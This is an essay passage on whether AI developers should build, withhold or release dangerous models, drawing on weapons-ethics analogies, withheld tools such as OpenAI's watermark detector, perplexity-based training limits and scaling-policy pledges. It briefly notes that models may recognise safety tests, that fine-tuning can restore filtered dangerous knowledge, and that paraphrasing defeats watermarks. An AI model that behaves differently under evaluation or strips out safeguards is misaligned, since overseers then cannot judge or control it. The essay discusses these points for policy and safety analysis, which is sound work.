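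Forge's other example is Leo Szilard, a physicist who pressed for research on an atomic bomb because he feared that the Nazis would build one first. Forge writes that by the time American scientists knew how to make most of their bombs, it was clear that Germany had no atomic bomb programme. Szilard and several colleagues asked the government to demonstrate the bomb on an uninhabited island, but it ignored them and bombed two Japanese cities.

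In *Designed to Kill*, Forge concludes that it is wrong to take part in weapons research, because its main purpose is to produce the means to harm people. He relies on what he calls the *means principle*: nobody should knowingly give other people a way to do harm, except where that harm would be justified.

The claim about purpose doesn't fit a general-purpose model, which people mostly use for harmless work. It fits better if a developer trains a model specifically to break into computers. The word "knowingly" also matters more here, because an AI developer may not know before training what its model will be able to do, whereas someone who works in a weapons laboratory knows what the products are for. Once tests show that the model can write working attacks, the developer does know. Publishing the weights would then break the principle unless the benefits justified the harm, and withholding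 them looks like a way to obey it.

The claim that designs last applies only partly to models. Anyone who copies the weights has a finished product, which is worse than having a blueprint for a rifle. But a model that is good at finding software flaws becomes less dangerous as people fix the software. By 2026, nobody had much reason to fear GPT-2 either. A model that could help someone make a pathogen would stay dangerous for longer.

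Szilard's experience is the strongest part of the argument against building a model in order to withhold it. The government that paid for the bomb, rather than a thief, decided how to use it. Researchers who train a dangerous model because their company has promised to keep it private are trusting the company's future executives and owners, and the government, to respect that promise. In 2026 a directive from the US Commerce Department led Anthropic to suspend two models. A government with that much influence might someday insist that a company hand over a model.

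Forge considers whether scientists could avoid the problem by working only on defensive weapons. He answers that no weapon is inherently defensive, since an aggressor also needs protection when his victim fights back. Precise bombs can help an attacker spare a hospital or hit it. Similarly, a model that finds flaws in a hospital's software can help someone fix them or exploit them.

He offers Kalashnikov only one consolation, which is to advise young scientists differently. They should work on weapons only when someone is about to attack their country, keep the patent, and license the weapon to the state until the threat has passed. Any remaining weapons should then be scrapped. He concedes that people may call this utopian. For an AI model, though, much of it is normal business practice, because a company that runs a model on its own computers sets the terms and can end access. Companies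 are less willing to scrap the model afterward. When OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, for example, it hoped to use the base model again.

### The option to release later

A developer that has built a model can test how dangerous it is instead of guessing. It can also release the model later, if it proves safer than expected or when defences are ready. These are the best reasons to think that withholding a model is better than never building it.

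Suppose a laboratory thinks its planned model is equally likely to be safe or dangerous. A safe model would do good worth 100. A dangerous one would do harm worth 1,000 if it got out. Never building it is worth zero. If the laboratory builds the model, tests it perfectly, and releases it only if it is safe, the average result depends on *q*, the chance that a dangerous model escapes:

expected value = ½ × 100 − ½ × *q* × 1,000 = 50 − 500 × *q*

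Building is better if the chance of escape is below 10%. If the possible harm were 10,000, the chance would have to be below 1%. The option to release later can therefore justify building a moderately dangerous model with decent security, but a catastrophic one needs near-perfect security. Real tests also give some wrong results, which makes building less attractive.

A laboratory that hasn't built the model also has the option to wait and train it later, when tests and security may be better. Once it has built the model, it can't go back to not knowing how to build it.

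*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) describes how the Polish physicist Joseph Rotblat realised in 1939 that splitting uranium could cause a chain reaction and an enormous explosion. He vowed to tell nobody. When war broke out, he decided that Germany was probably working on a bomb, so he told his colleagues, and Britain's bomb project began. He later left the Manhattan Project, having concluded that he had overestimated the German threat. Nobody stole Rotblat's secret; he chose to share it, and by the time he reconsidered, it was too late to take it back.

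A company that sincerely decides to withhold a model could later be tempted to find a reason to release it, especially if a competitor is taking its customers. On the other hand, one more laboratory's knowledge adds little to the danger if several rivals already know how to build the model. Rotblat correctly assumed that other scientists were doing similar experiments, so his silence could have delayed the atomic bomb only if they had kept quiet too.

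### "Someone else will build it"

At a conference on 31 May 2011, Google's executive chairman, Eric Schmidt, said of face recognition, "We actually built that technology and we withheld it." Consumer Watchdog's *Should you believe what Eric Schmidt says, or what Google does?* quotes him giving privacy as the reason. The Star Tribune reported from a talk at the University of Minnesota that the system took a picture of a room and identified the people in it. It had a 50% chance of recognising someone who was facing the camera and had at least 13 pictures on the internet. Earlier that May, according to The Register (2011), Schmidt had predicted that "some company is going to cross that line."

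By January 2020, when the journalist Kashmir Hill exposed the company, Clearview AI had copied 3 billion photographs from sites such as Facebook and Venmo without asking anyone, and built a search engine for faces that it offered to the police. Hill told EFF's podcast she had learned that Google and Facebook had already developed such tools and held them back. She had expected to find a technical genius behind Clearview, but came to see its product as "more of an ethical breakthrough than a technological breakthrough".

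Somebody else did build it, but several years later. One of the first uses of Clearview's tool was at a party for Donald Trump's supporters in January 2017, more than five years after Schmidt's remarks. Part of that delay was probably technical, since a system that misses half the faces isn't much use. Clearview was a small company selling mainly to the police, and regulators in Europe, Canada and Australia found that it had broken the law. Acting against it might have been harder if Google had already given the same tool to everyone with a phone. Other face search engines are now open to the public, so the large companies' restraint delayed and limited the harm but didn't prevent it.

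It would probably have made little difference if Google had never built its system. Nothing in Hill's account suggests that Clearview used it. Clearview needed photographs, which social networks had encouraged people to post in public. Google's main contribution may have been Schmidt's statement that the technology worked. Consumer Watchdog was sceptical about Google's restraint, because Google bought a face-recognition firm soon afterwards.

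In the second case the replacement came much faster. Anthropic has said it trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and used it for safety research instead of releasing it. OpenAI launched ChatGPT that November, and other companies hurried to release their own chatbots. Anthropic released Claude in March 2023. If Anthropic had hoped to avoid starting a race, it delayed one by a few months at most. Nobody can know how OpenAI would have reacted to an earlier release of Claude, so the case doesn't prove that withholding it achieved nothing.

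Some people use "someone else will build it" as an excuse, arguing that their own part doesn't count because the harm will happen anyway. Frances Howard-Snyder's example of an SS officer, Franz, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, is a good answer to this. Franz tortures a prisoner to death. If he had stayed at home with a sore throat, his colleague Hans would have done the same thing at the same time. Nobody thinks this makes Franz any less guilty.

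Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution Overview* argues that if powerful AI is "coming regardless", it is better to have developers focused on safety at the front. Its *Core Views on AI Safety* adds that the company might prefer slower progress but has to prepare for "the outcomes we anticipate and not the ones we hope for". Franz can't use this defence, because his taking part made nothing better. Anthropic's argument depends on whether other companies would build the same models, whether they would be less careful, and whether Anthropic speeds up the whole industry by competing. The launch of ChatGPT supports the claim that others would build them. The argument is weakest on whether Anthropic speeds up the industry, since one company's success often persuades others to move faster.

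When researchers make this argument about publishing, Shevlane and Dafoe tell them to ask, "what decision would I want rolled out across the whole field?" The same question applies to building a model. Laboratories choosing one rule for the whole field would probably choose not to train a dangerous model.

It is hard to decide who belongs to the field. Google and Facebook acted as if they had agreed on a rule, but a little-known start-up ignored it. The question is more useful for frontier models, because few organisations can afford to train them. But a laboratory that follows a rule its rivals reject may lose its influence and still fail to prevent the harm.

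Withholding also looks worse when every developer does it than when only one does. If nobody builds the model, no weights exist. If every developer builds it and keeps it private, the public still can't use it, but there are several copies, and a different group of people decides what happens to each.

### Five holders, one release

Bostrom and colleagues imagine scientists who accidentally create an airborne form of HIV. Publishing the discovery might help people who are preparing defences, or people who want a weapon. Most of the group think publishing is too risky, but one member disagrees and mentions the discovery at a conference. Bostrom and colleagues call this the *unilateralist's curse*. When any member of a group can act alone, the most optimistic member decides for everyone, even if they all mean well.

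Suppose that releasing a model would be a mistake, that *N* developers have it, and that each has a chance *p* of wrongly deciding to release it. The chance that at least one of them does so is:

1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*

If five developers each have an independent 10% chance of wrongly releasing a model, the chance that all five avoid it is 0.9⁵, or 59%, so the chance of at least one wrongful release is 41%. With ten developers, it is 65%. The same calculation applies to theft if each developer has a 10% chance of having its weights stolen.

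The formula assumes that the developers make their mistakes independently. But they read the same research and hire one another's staff, so they will often make the same mistakes. If they always made the same decision, the chance would stay at 10% however many developers there were. On the other hand, the paper assumes that everyone cares only about the common good. A company that can make money from a release may have more than a 10% chance of convincing itself to go ahead.

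A developer can partly correct for the curse without consulting anyone. Its decision to release makes a difference only if every other developer has decided against releasing, which is a sign that its own judgment may be wrong. It should therefore release the model only if the benefits seem to exceed the harm by a clear margin, and the margin should grow with the number of developers. In one version of the paper's mathematical model, the right margin is about half the typical error in a developer's estimate when there are two developers, and about equal to that error when there are four.

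The curse applies to building as well. If five laboratories could train a model that none of them should, and each has a 10% chance of wrongly going ahead, the chance that at least one does is again 41%. But releasing the model would then take a second mistake. If that mistake also has a 10% chance and is independent of the first, each laboratory has a 1% chance of making both, and the chance that any of them wrongly releases the model falls to about 5%. If all five had built the model and relied only on withholding it, the chance would be 41%.

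The 5% figure is too low, because a laboratory optimistic enough to build a dangerous model will probably be optimistic about releasing it too. If half of the laboratories that wrongly built the model also wrongly released it, the overall chance of a wrongful release would be 23%. Even then, a group of laboratories that seriously considers whether to build has a safeguard that it would lose if they all built first and decided about release later.

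Critics object that people who act alone have often been right. The forum post *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* notes that Bostrom and colleagues admit history doesn't clearly support their advice. Daniel Ellsberg, for example, leaked the Pentagon Papers about the Vietnam War, although most people with access to them presumably thought he shouldn't. Bostrom and colleagues reply that people may remember the successes better than the failures, and that past societies already discouraged independence too strongly. For AI, the example supports telling the public that a dangerous model exists more than it supports releasing one, because Ellsberg's documents revealed what his government knew but couldn't be used to attack, say, a hospital.

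Groups have sometimes managed to decide together. In 1974 American microbiologists agreed to stop research on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different sources, until they had discussed its safety. They kept to the agreement until a conference at Asilomar in February 1975 produced guidelines for continuing. Their agreement was about whether to do the work at all, so it is a precedent for agreeing not to build a model as well as not to release one.

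Bostrom and colleagues also suggest a majority vote among everyone able to act, but they note that people who thought the project was a bad idea may never have developed the ability, and so would have no vote. A vote among the owners of a dangerous model would leave out every laboratory that had refused to build one. The voters would be those who had been least worried from the start, and a cautious laboratory might build the model just to have a say. As a possible remedy, Bostrom and colleagues mention giving a vote to everyone the decision would affect.

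## Does holding a useful model create a duty to share it?

Few people would blame a laboratory for never building a flaw-finding model, even though such a model could help hospitals repair their software. They might well blame a laboratory that had built one, knew that criminals were attacking hospitals, and kept the model to itself. Similarly, a chemist who has a cure for a fatal disease and tells nobody seems to wrong the patients who die, while a chemist who spent the same years studying paint does not.

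If holding a useful model creates a duty to share it, withholding the model can be worse than never building it. Sharing the model so that people can benefit from it can also conflict with the duties to protect people from it by guarding it and warning them about it.

### The duty of rescue

The best-known argument for such a duty comes from Singer's *Famine, Affluence, and Morality* (1972), written while at least nine million refugees from East Bengal needed food, shelter and medical care. His principle, as quoted in Giving What We Can's *Famine, Affluence and Morality, by Peter Singer*, is that if we can prevent something bad without sacrificing "anything of comparable moral importance", we ought to do it. For example, someone who walks past a shallow pond and sees a child drowning should wade in, even if it ruins her clothes. Singer thinks it makes no difference whether the child is near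 or far away, or whether other people could help too.

For a laboratory with a finished model, scanning one more hospital's software may take only some computing time. That would be a small sacrifice, like muddying one's clothes to save a drowning child. The duty also allows the laboratory to charge hospitals that are able to pay, just as the rescuer can send the child's parents the cleaning bill.

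Sharing a model might endanger other people, unlike wading into a pond to save a drowning child. A closer comparison is a rescuer whose only boat could run over other swimmers. Singer's principle requires us to prevent harm only when we can do so without sacrificing anything of comparable moral importance, and an injury to another swimmer is of comparable importance. The laboratory therefore has to compare the harm that sharing the model would prevent with the harm it would risk.

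Suppose, using invented numbers, that each organisation admitted to a restricted model adds a 0.1% chance of a leak, and that a leak would do 2,000 units of harm. Each admission then adds 2 units of expected harm. The developer should admit a hospital network if access would prevent 10 units of harm, but not a small office where it would prevent 1. If better checks on users cut the chance of a leak to 0.04%, each admission adds 0.8 units, and the developer should admit the office too. A developer that could cheaply improve its security therefore can't keep citing the risk of a leak as a reason to refuse access.

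This calculation treats harm that the laboratory enables as no worse than harm it fails to prevent. People who think enabling harm is worse would want the benefit to far exceed the risk. On either view, the duty rarely extends to publishing a dangerous model's weights, because publishing makes them available to criminals as well as hospitals.

### Does the duty reward people who never build?

If the duty to share a useful tool falls only on those who have one, a company can avoid the duty by never building one. Suppose a company could spend 100 developing a tool for which hospitals would pay 150. If it had to give the tool away as soon as it worked, it would lose 100, so it would spend the money on something else and the hospitals would not get the tool. Letting the company recover its costs removes much of this problem, but the company might still prefer to avoid the obligation.

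One reply is that people can also have duties to develop remedies. Singer's principle is about what we have the power to prevent, and a company may have the power to make a remedy it doesn't yet own. The two chemists would then differ mainly in how much they had to give up to help and how sure they could be of succeeding. The first only has to open the freezer. The second would have had to give up years of other work for a cure she might never have found, and thousands of other chemists could have tried instead. If she had been one experiment away from the cure and had stopped to avoid the trouble of sharing it, she would look much more like the first chemist.

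A duty to develop remedies doesn't oblige a laboratory to build every useful model, since almost any dangerous model would be useful to somebody. A laboratory that thinks a flaw-finding model is too risky could pay engineers to install existing fixes in hospitals, which is often the slowest part of the work. This would help the same people without creating weights that someone could steal. But having no model is a poor excuse for not helping at all.

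### The detector that OpenAI kept

In August 2024 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had a tool for recognising text written by ChatGPT. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI has a "highly accurate" ChatGPT text detector* (2024), staff had discussed the tool for about two years and it had been ready for about one. The newspaper quoted an insider as saying that releasing it was "just a matter of pressing a button" (reproduced in Language Log's *Watermarking AI output, again*).

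The tool grew out of an idea that the computer scientist Scott Aaronson had in 2022 while working at OpenAI. A language model usually has several reasonable choices for the next word and picks among them partly at random. If "warm" and "cool" are equally likely, a scheme like Aaronson's uses a secret key and the preceding words to produce a number between 0 and 1 for each, and the model picks the word with the higher number. The choice looks random to a reader, but the higher of two random numbers averages 2/3, while the numbers for words that a person chose would average 1/2. A detector with the key can find this hidden pattern, called a *watermark*, by adding up the small difference over a few hundred words.

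The method was reportedly 99.9% effective when given enough text, but that figure is hard to interpret without knowing how many of the errors were false accusations. OpenAI worried that even rare false accusations would add up over large volumes of text, as they would have with its GPT-2 detector.

OpenAI's *Understanding the source of what we see and hear online* (2024) gives two other main reasons for withholding the tool. The watermark survived paraphrasing, but a cheat could remove it by translating the text or having another model reword it. The tool might also stigmatise people who use ChatGPT to write in a second language. A reader of Language Log described one such user, a science professor fluent in English, who found routine emails slow to write until he had ChatGPT to draft them. A detector that correctly identified his emails as AI-written could still damage his reputation.

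OpenAI also had a commercial reason to withhold its detection tool. Willison (2024) quotes the newspaper's account of two surveys from April 2023. People worldwide supported a detection tool by four to one, but nearly 30% of ChatGPT users said they would use it less if it had watermarks and a rival's product didn't. Willison concluded that a company acting alone would lose customers without stopping determined cheats, who could switch to another model. Less determined cheats might not have switched, and Language Log expected "naive cheaters" to be caught once such tools were in general use.

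Google began watermarking its AI products in 2023, and its researchers found no appreciable difference in how users rated marked and unmarked answers in a study of 20 million responses, according to Hindustan Times' *Watermarking AI-generated text is getting easier*. Anthropic announced a text watermark in August 2026. OpenAI followed in October with textGrain, for users in the European Union, where the AI Act now requires companies to make generated text detectable by machine. OpenAI's earlier tool had been ready for roughly three years by then.

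OpenAI's published tests of textGrain partly support its earlier caution. Desmarais reports in *AI Text Watermarking May Not Be Able to Meet the E.U.'s New…* that the detector recognised about 80% of watermarked passages of roughly 150 words and 95% of those of roughly 300 words, with a false-positive rate of 1%. In another test on the longer passages, replacing a tenth of the words with synonyms cut detection from 92% to 66%, and replacing up to a quarter cut it to 17%. Cybernews' *OpenAI will watermark ChatGPT texts in EU, but there's a catch* notes that the detector does worse on recipes and mathematics, where the model has fewer words to choose from.

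Suppose a teacher checks 1,000 essays of about 300 words, and ChatGPT wrote 100 of them. At these rates, the detector would flag about 92 of the 100, along with nine of the 900 that students wrote themselves. If every cheat replaced a quarter of the words, it would flag 17 of their essays and the same nine others, so about a third of the accused students would be innocent. OpenAI, citing the tool's limitations, currently gives the detector only to approved researchers and expert organisations, so teachers can't run this check. Wider access would also let a cheat test an essay and keep editing until it passed.

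The reasons OpenAI gave in 2024 were therefore sound, but they don't fully explain its decision. The method still had the same limits in 2026, yet the company introduced a watermark once the law required one. A legal requirement also reduces the commercial risk, because rivals selling in Europe have to comply too. Some risk remains, since DeepSeek and other developers of open-weight models have not added watermarks.

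The detector is a weak example of a duty to rescue, because it would have helped teachers and honest students but would not have saved lives, and it would have harmed some people. But OpenAI also had a responsibility because its own product had made the cheating easy. Never having made a remedy is a much weaker defence for a company that helped to cause the problem than for one that had no part in it. A company that sold a chatbot and never tried to build a detector would have no remedy to share, but it would hardly deserve more credit than OpenAI.

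### Who gets protected first?

A developer has to decide which outsiders can use its most capable models. By June 2026, organisations had spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access to Mythos Preview, according to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers*. Security companies, which have long competed on talent, data and infrastructure, now also compete for permission to use a model, and the developer that grants it may sell security products of its own.

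The argument for selective access is that it could protect more people than the alternatives. Giving the model to everyone would help attackers, and giving it to nobody would treat everyone equally but leave software flaws in place. As a compromise, OpenAI gave vetted researchers a less restricted version of GPT-5.5 to look for flaws and study malicious software, Axios reported.

Giving some defenders access first can be fair even to those who have to wait. A hospital with too little vaccine may start with its nurses, because a healthy nurse protects patients. Similarly, a developer should start with the makers of operating systems and browsers, whose repairs reach billions of people who never applied for access. This reasoning doesn't justify early access for a security firm that uses the model to win customers from a competitor, or for a bank that repairs only its own systems. Repairs to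 operating systems and browsers also do little for a water company that runs old, specialised software in a country where nobody has access.

One way to test a list of users is to apply the philosopher John Rawls's *veil of ignorance*, which means judging a rule as if you didn't know your own place in society. Montreal AI Ethics Institute's *Publication Norms for Responsible AI* (2020) recommends this test to people who review AI research. Someone who might be running either a large American bank or a rural hospital in Kenya would probably accept that browser makers get access first, but would be less willing to put the bank ahead of the hospital because the bank had better contacts at the AI company.

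The report, based partly on two workshops in May 2020, also warns that people can use rules for responsible release to hide self-interest. People with a stake in a model could use an "alternative release" strategy as a loophole to suppress research showing that it is risky, protecting their financial interests without being accused of censorship. They could also exaggerate the dangers of work by marginalised researchers. The warning is hypothetical and concerns journals and research findings, but it applies easily to a company that decides who may use its own model. According to Axios, selective access gives the developers "the best of both worlds", since they can keep hacking abilities away from criminals and still charge for them as they prepare to sell shares.

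A commercial benefit doesn't prove that a safety reason is false, as the detector shows. Outsiders can check whether the restriction also puts the developer at a disadvantage. A company that says a model is too dangerous for its competitors, but uses it freely to build its own next product, keeps a private advantage. Its claim would be easier to believe if it also limited its own staff's use of the model, as Anthropic did with the model it delayed in November.

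The Montreal AI Ethics Institute suggests that publishers keep a public list of the papers they reject, with reasons, and let authors appeal to a second committee. An access programme could adopt both ideas, but publish the number of refusals by country and type of organisation instead of names, because a list of refused hospitals would give attackers targets. An outside panel could hear the appeals.

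Another remedy is to publish the weights. In Princeton Engineering's *Is AI too dangerous to release openly?*, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in 2024 that the concentration of power in a few technology companies was perhaps the greatest danger of AI, and that open models counteracted it. They had found very little evidence that open language models helped criminals more than closed ones did, though they accepted that open image generators had already proved riskier. Their evidence on language models came from models far weaker than those of 2026, so it can't show that Mythos Preview would have been safe to publish. Their argument about power doesn't depend on how capable the models are, and it arguably matters more as the models improve.

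### Sharing the results without the model

A developer can avoid part of this conflict by running the model itself and giving away what it produces.

| What the developer shares | Who benefits without access | What still requires access |
|---|---|---|
| A finished software repair | Everyone who installs it | Searching private code, or code written later |
| A report of a flaw | The program's users, if its maker has time to act | Checking the report and testing possible repairs |
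| A mathematical proof | Anyone who can use the theorem | Trying related problems and measuring how often the model fails |
| A verdict on one picture or recording | The person who asked | Studying the detector's mistakes |

A developer that withholds a model can protect users most by using it to repair software. A Firefox update that fixes a flaw makes users safer even if they have never heard of the model that found it, and they don't have to be judged trustworthy to receive it. Such updates can't help a hospital whose booking system was written by a local contractor, because the model's developer has never seen that code. Reporting flaws helps less than fixing them, since it leaves most of the work to maintainers who may already be overwhelmed. A developer that wants to help maintainers should pay for people to check and fix the flaws as well as for the computing time to find them.

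The arrangement in the last row already exists. In May 2026 OpenAI opened a public tool that checks whether a picture came from its products, and it added audio in July, according to OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026). The public gets a result for each file, but the result is inconclusive if the tool finds no watermark or signed label, because someone may have removed them.

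The duty of rescue also applies most strongly to sharing results. Suppose a model finds a flaw that would let an intruder switch off a particular make of heart monitor. The developer knows who is in danger and how to prevent it, and privately telling the manufacturer takes almost no effort and gives criminals no new tool. Keeping quiet would be much like walking past the pond. A laboratory that had never built the model would not know about the flaw, so it could not be at fault in the same way.

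A developer that publishes a model's results still chooses which questions the model works on, and it may prefer famous questions to useful ones. Outsiders have more say if the developer runs a service that accepts requests, as Anthropic's scanning tool does for maintainers of open-source software. But to use such a service, a hospital would have to send its private code to an AI company and trust that company with a list of its weak points.

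## Can dangerous models be ruled out before they are built?

A developer that refuses to build dangerous models has to guess which plans would produce one, based on a budget for computing power, a collection of text and a forecast of how well the finished model will predict more text. If it instead builds a flaw-finding model, withholds it and shares only the repairs, it knows roughly what the model can do.

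Some guesswork remains even with a finished model. According to The New Republic's *Anthropic’s Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects*, Anthropic warned investors in its prospectus, before selling shares to the public, that "emergent capabilities may not be discovered until after a model has been deployed". Dagens PS's *Anthropics prospekt innehåller både risker och krav på nya modeller* reports that a draft of the prospectus also said models may recognise the company's tests, which severely limits its ability to judge their safety. Still, a developer can run further tests on a finished model, which isn't possible when the model is only a plan.

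### What perplexity measures

In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published by OpenAI on 22 November 2026, the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that developers use a measure called *perplexity* to set common limits on the models they build. The measure applies to the model produced by *pretraining*, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text.

At each point in a text, a language model gives a probability to every possible next token. To calculate perplexity, a researcher looks up the probability that the model gave to the token that really came next, takes its logarithm, reverses the sign and averages the results over the whole text. That average is the log-perplexity. Raising the number *e* (about 2.718) to that power gives the perplexity, which matches the standard definition in Taylor and McCoy, in *The Weighted Perplexity Benchmark*:

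log-perplexity = −(1/*N*) × (ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*ₙ)

perplexity = *e*^(log-perplexity)

Suppose a model gave the three tokens in a text probabilities of 50%, 25% and 100%. The negative natural logs of these probabilities are 0.69, 1.39 and 0. Their average, 0.69, is the log-perplexity, so the perplexity is 2. This means the model's predictions were, on average, as uncertain as a choice between two equally likely options, and lower scores mean better predictions.

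OpenAI measures its models on a fixed snapshot of its own code that it keeps out of their training, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*. The third column below converts Pachocki's scores into the typical probability a model assigned to the correct token, assuming he used natural logarithms.

| Model | Log-perplexity | Typical probability of the correct token | What the model could do |
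|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 37% | Hold a fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 40% | Make good use of step-by-step reasoning |
| A later, unnamed model | about 0.76 | 47% | Solve open problems in mathematics |
| Models still to come | 0.70 to 0.68 | 50% to 51% | Unknown |

Between GPT-4 and the model that began solving open problems, the typical probability rose by only seven percentage points. Nobody could have predicted from that rise that a model would soon produce new proofs. Pachocki writes that it was "not at all clear a priori" that these abilities would appear at these scores. He expects more "transformative capabilities" between 0.70 and 0.68, but doesn't know what they will be and thinks OpenAI may not be testing for them yet. thezvi quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing advocate of halting AI development, as saying that nobody had predicted which abilities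 would appear at which scores.

Developers can forecast fairly accurately how well their next model will predict text, but may still not know whether it will be able to break into a bank's computer systems. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes how OpenAI used small models, trained with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's computing power, to forecast how well GPT-4 would predict the company's own code. The report also acknowledges that some abilities remained hard to predict.

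### A speed limit for pretraining

Pachocki wants developers to agree on a first limit, based on perplexity and other measurements, and not to cross it until they can understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. They would then set further limits in the same way. One milestone he suggests is a successor to the current practice of monitoring models through their written reasoning.

Pachocki is in a hurry because of what happened in mathematics. OpenAI had been giving its models open problems for more than a year, and solutions suddenly came one after another once it switched to the model that scored 0.76. He thinks a similar burst is conceivable in pretraining research as soon as 2027, and he doubts safety research would keep up. He attributes most of OpenAI's faster progress in 2026 to years of research and investment in computing power, though AI has already contributed to the design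 of its newest models.

A developer could obey such a limit without foreseeing any particular ability. It could forecast the model's score before an expensive training run, then cancel or shrink the run if the score would cross the limit. But PYMNTS points out that Pachocki set no first limit and no date. International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026), citing Reuters, adds that the proposal doesn't specify the milestone, how to measure it or who would verify it.

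Pachocki acknowledges that perplexity leaves out progress made after pretraining. Teaching a model to reason before it answers makes it much more capable without improving its perplexity. On thezvi's reading of OpenAI's graph, GPT-5.2 scored about the same as GPT-4, a model nearly three years older, and most of the company's progress in between came from training after pretraining. If developers had agreed in 2023 on a limit slightly below GPT-4's score, the limit would have allowed most of that progress.

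Scores from different companies are also hard to compare, because the companies divide text into tokens differently. Suppose two models both give a short passage an overall probability of 1 in 16. If the first model divides it into two tokens, its log-perplexity is 1.39. If the second divides it into four, its log-perplexity is 0.69, although it predicted the passage no better. Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft's AI division, suggested dividing by the number of bytes in the text instead of the number of tokens. He also published a score of 0.819 for the base model of Microsoft's MAI-2. He could compare this score directly with OpenAI's because both companies used the same test and divided text the same way. OpenAI had given Microsoft special permission to use the test, so other companies can't simply do the same.

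Some text is impossible to predict, so the lowest possible score is above zero, but nobody knows what it is. If it were 0.60, going from 0.76 to 0.68 would remove half of the error that a model could still avoid. If it were 0.30, the same step would remove about a sixth. Developers choosing the distance between one limit and the next therefore don't know how big an improvement they are allowing.

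Perplexity can also rank models differently from accuracy. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026), which researchers at Google DeepMind wrote months before Pachocki's proposal, shows that a more confident model needs a matching gain in accuracy to get a better score. For example, suppose two models make a series of choices between two answers. The first always gives the correct answer a probability of 45%, so it picks the wrong one every time, yet its log-perplexity is 0.80. The second gives the correct answer 90% half the time and 10% the other half, so it is right half the time, but its log-perplexity is much worse, at 1.20. An overconfident model could therefore stay within a perplexity limit while being better at the work people were worried about.

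A company could also try to stay within the limit by training its model on less material that resembles the test. Pachocki notes that GPT-2 and GPT-3 are worse at predicting code than their general ability would suggest, because of what OpenAI trained them on. An agreed test would need to cover a wide range of text, and someone outside the companies would have to keep it secret.

Toby Ord, a philosopher who studies risks to humanity's future, suspected that the shape of OpenAI's graph was an artefact of how the company had measured it. thezvi thinks this is unlikely but possible, and adds that a better score may not have caused the leap in mathematics, because many other things were improving at the same time.

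Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, still called perplexity a natural thing to track and limit, and hoped that other companies would publish their scores. Anthropic had not, and thezvi thought that securities law might prevent it from doing so until 14 December, because it had just sold shares. Publishing has a drawback even for a company that is free to do it. Pachocki accepted that competitors would learn from the figures where OpenAI stood, and the figures could also give a target to any rival that wants a model able to solve open problems in mathematics.

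### Refusing the useful models too

According to Pachocki, transformative abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics both appeared once OpenAI's scores fell below 0.8. A limit at 0.8 might have kept the company from making a model that could carry out serious attacks, but it would probably also have deprived mathematicians of new theorems and software makers of a tool for finding flaws. Pretraining improves many abilities together, so a developer that wants to be sure of avoiding one may have to give up a whole class of models.

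A developer that can't foresee the harm from its next model can't foresee most of the benefits either. That strengthens the case for building the model and deciding about release afterwards, but the developer can only withhold the abilities that its tests reveal. If an ability the tests miss might be catastrophic, no number of new theorems or similar benefits would justify the risk.

A developer can build a model but leave certain subjects out of its training data. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) filtered out documents related to biological threats before training models with 6.9 billion parameters. The filtering greatly reduced the models' knowledge of such threats without worsening their performance on unrelated tests, and the knowledge was hard to restore by fine-tuning on up to 300 million tokens of relevant text. The models could still use dangerous information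 supplied to them, for example through a search tool.

Leaving out data worked less well for Evo 2, a model trained on DNA. Its developers excluded viruses that infect plants, animals and other organisms with complex cells, and published the weights in 2025. In *Open-weight genome language model safeguards*, Black and colleagues (2025) recovered some of the missing ability by fine-tuning the model on viruses that infect people.

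Filtering training data is most promising where the danger depends on specialised facts. But finding software flaws depends mainly on understanding code, so a developer could hardly remove that skill without making the model a poor programmer. This would also make the model less useful to hospital staff trying to repair their systems.

A developer can also pretrain a model and then decline to train it for a particular kind of work. Pachocki distinguishes creating a model with unpredictable abilities from bringing those abilities out through later training. For example, GPT-4 could benefit from reasoning in steps before OpenAI developed this into its reasoning models. But if an ability is already latent in the weights, a thief or a later manager who disagreed with the original decision could bring it out by fine-tuning. The developer would still have to guard the weights, so declining the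 later training is closer to withholding a model than to never building it.

### Promises to pause

In its first Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, Anthropic promised to pause development if its models advanced beyond its ability to keep them safe, according to Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford*. The policy sorted models by level of danger and set safeguards for each level. Anthropic also promised to define the fourth level, including the warning signs that a model was approaching it, before training a model that reached the third.

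In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with third-level protections, after tests suggested that the model might help a novice make a biological weapon. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported that the company's policy by then contained only general thresholds for the fourth level, without the detailed warning signs it had promised. The company replied that the 2023 policy was outdated and that it had revised its approach in 2024. The promise may have been hard to keep partly because it required Anthropic to describe early signs of dangers that nobody had yet seen in a model.

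At a summit in Seoul in 2024, 16 other companies made similar promises. They agreed to assess the risks of their models before release and, "as appropriate, before and during training" (quoted in Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026, *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*). They also agreed that in an extreme case they would not develop a model at all if they couldn't keep its risks below a threshold that each company set for itself.

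Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause in February 2026. Version 3.0 of the policy contains "Frontier Safety Roadmaps", goals that the company publishes and grades itself on. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told *Time* that unilateral commitments no longer made sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. thezvi reports in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode listed this change among reasons to doubt the company's commitment to safety. Amodei answered with his own list of costly decisions, including delaying Mythos and strictly filtering biological requests.

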